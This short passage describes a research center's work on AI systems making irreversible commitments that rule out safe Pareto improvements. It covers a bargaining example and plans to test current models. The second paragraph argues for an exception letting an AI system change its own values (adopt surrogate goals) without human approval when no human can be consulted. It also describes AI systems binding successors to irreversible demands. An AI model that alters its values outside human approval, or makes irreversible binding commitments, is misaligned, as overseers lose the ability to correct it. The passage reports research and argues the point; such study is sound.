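The Center is especially concerned that AI systems, or the people who run them, will make irreversible commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. For example, two systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either could see the other's commitment. If each instead promised to back down when their demands conflicted, the other could exploit that promise by demanding more. The Center plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, study when agents would choose to take part in safe Pareto improvements, and prepare for AI systems to do more of this research. It acknowledges that results from today's models may not apply to later ones, and that discouraging hasty commitments could also delay useful ones.

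One of its examples shows how a sensible listed rule could do harm. Developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone, the system could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal, even though the goal might make later conflicts less destructive. The Center suggests an exception that allows surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human. That would solve this problem, but only because someone thought of it before the rule became irreversible.
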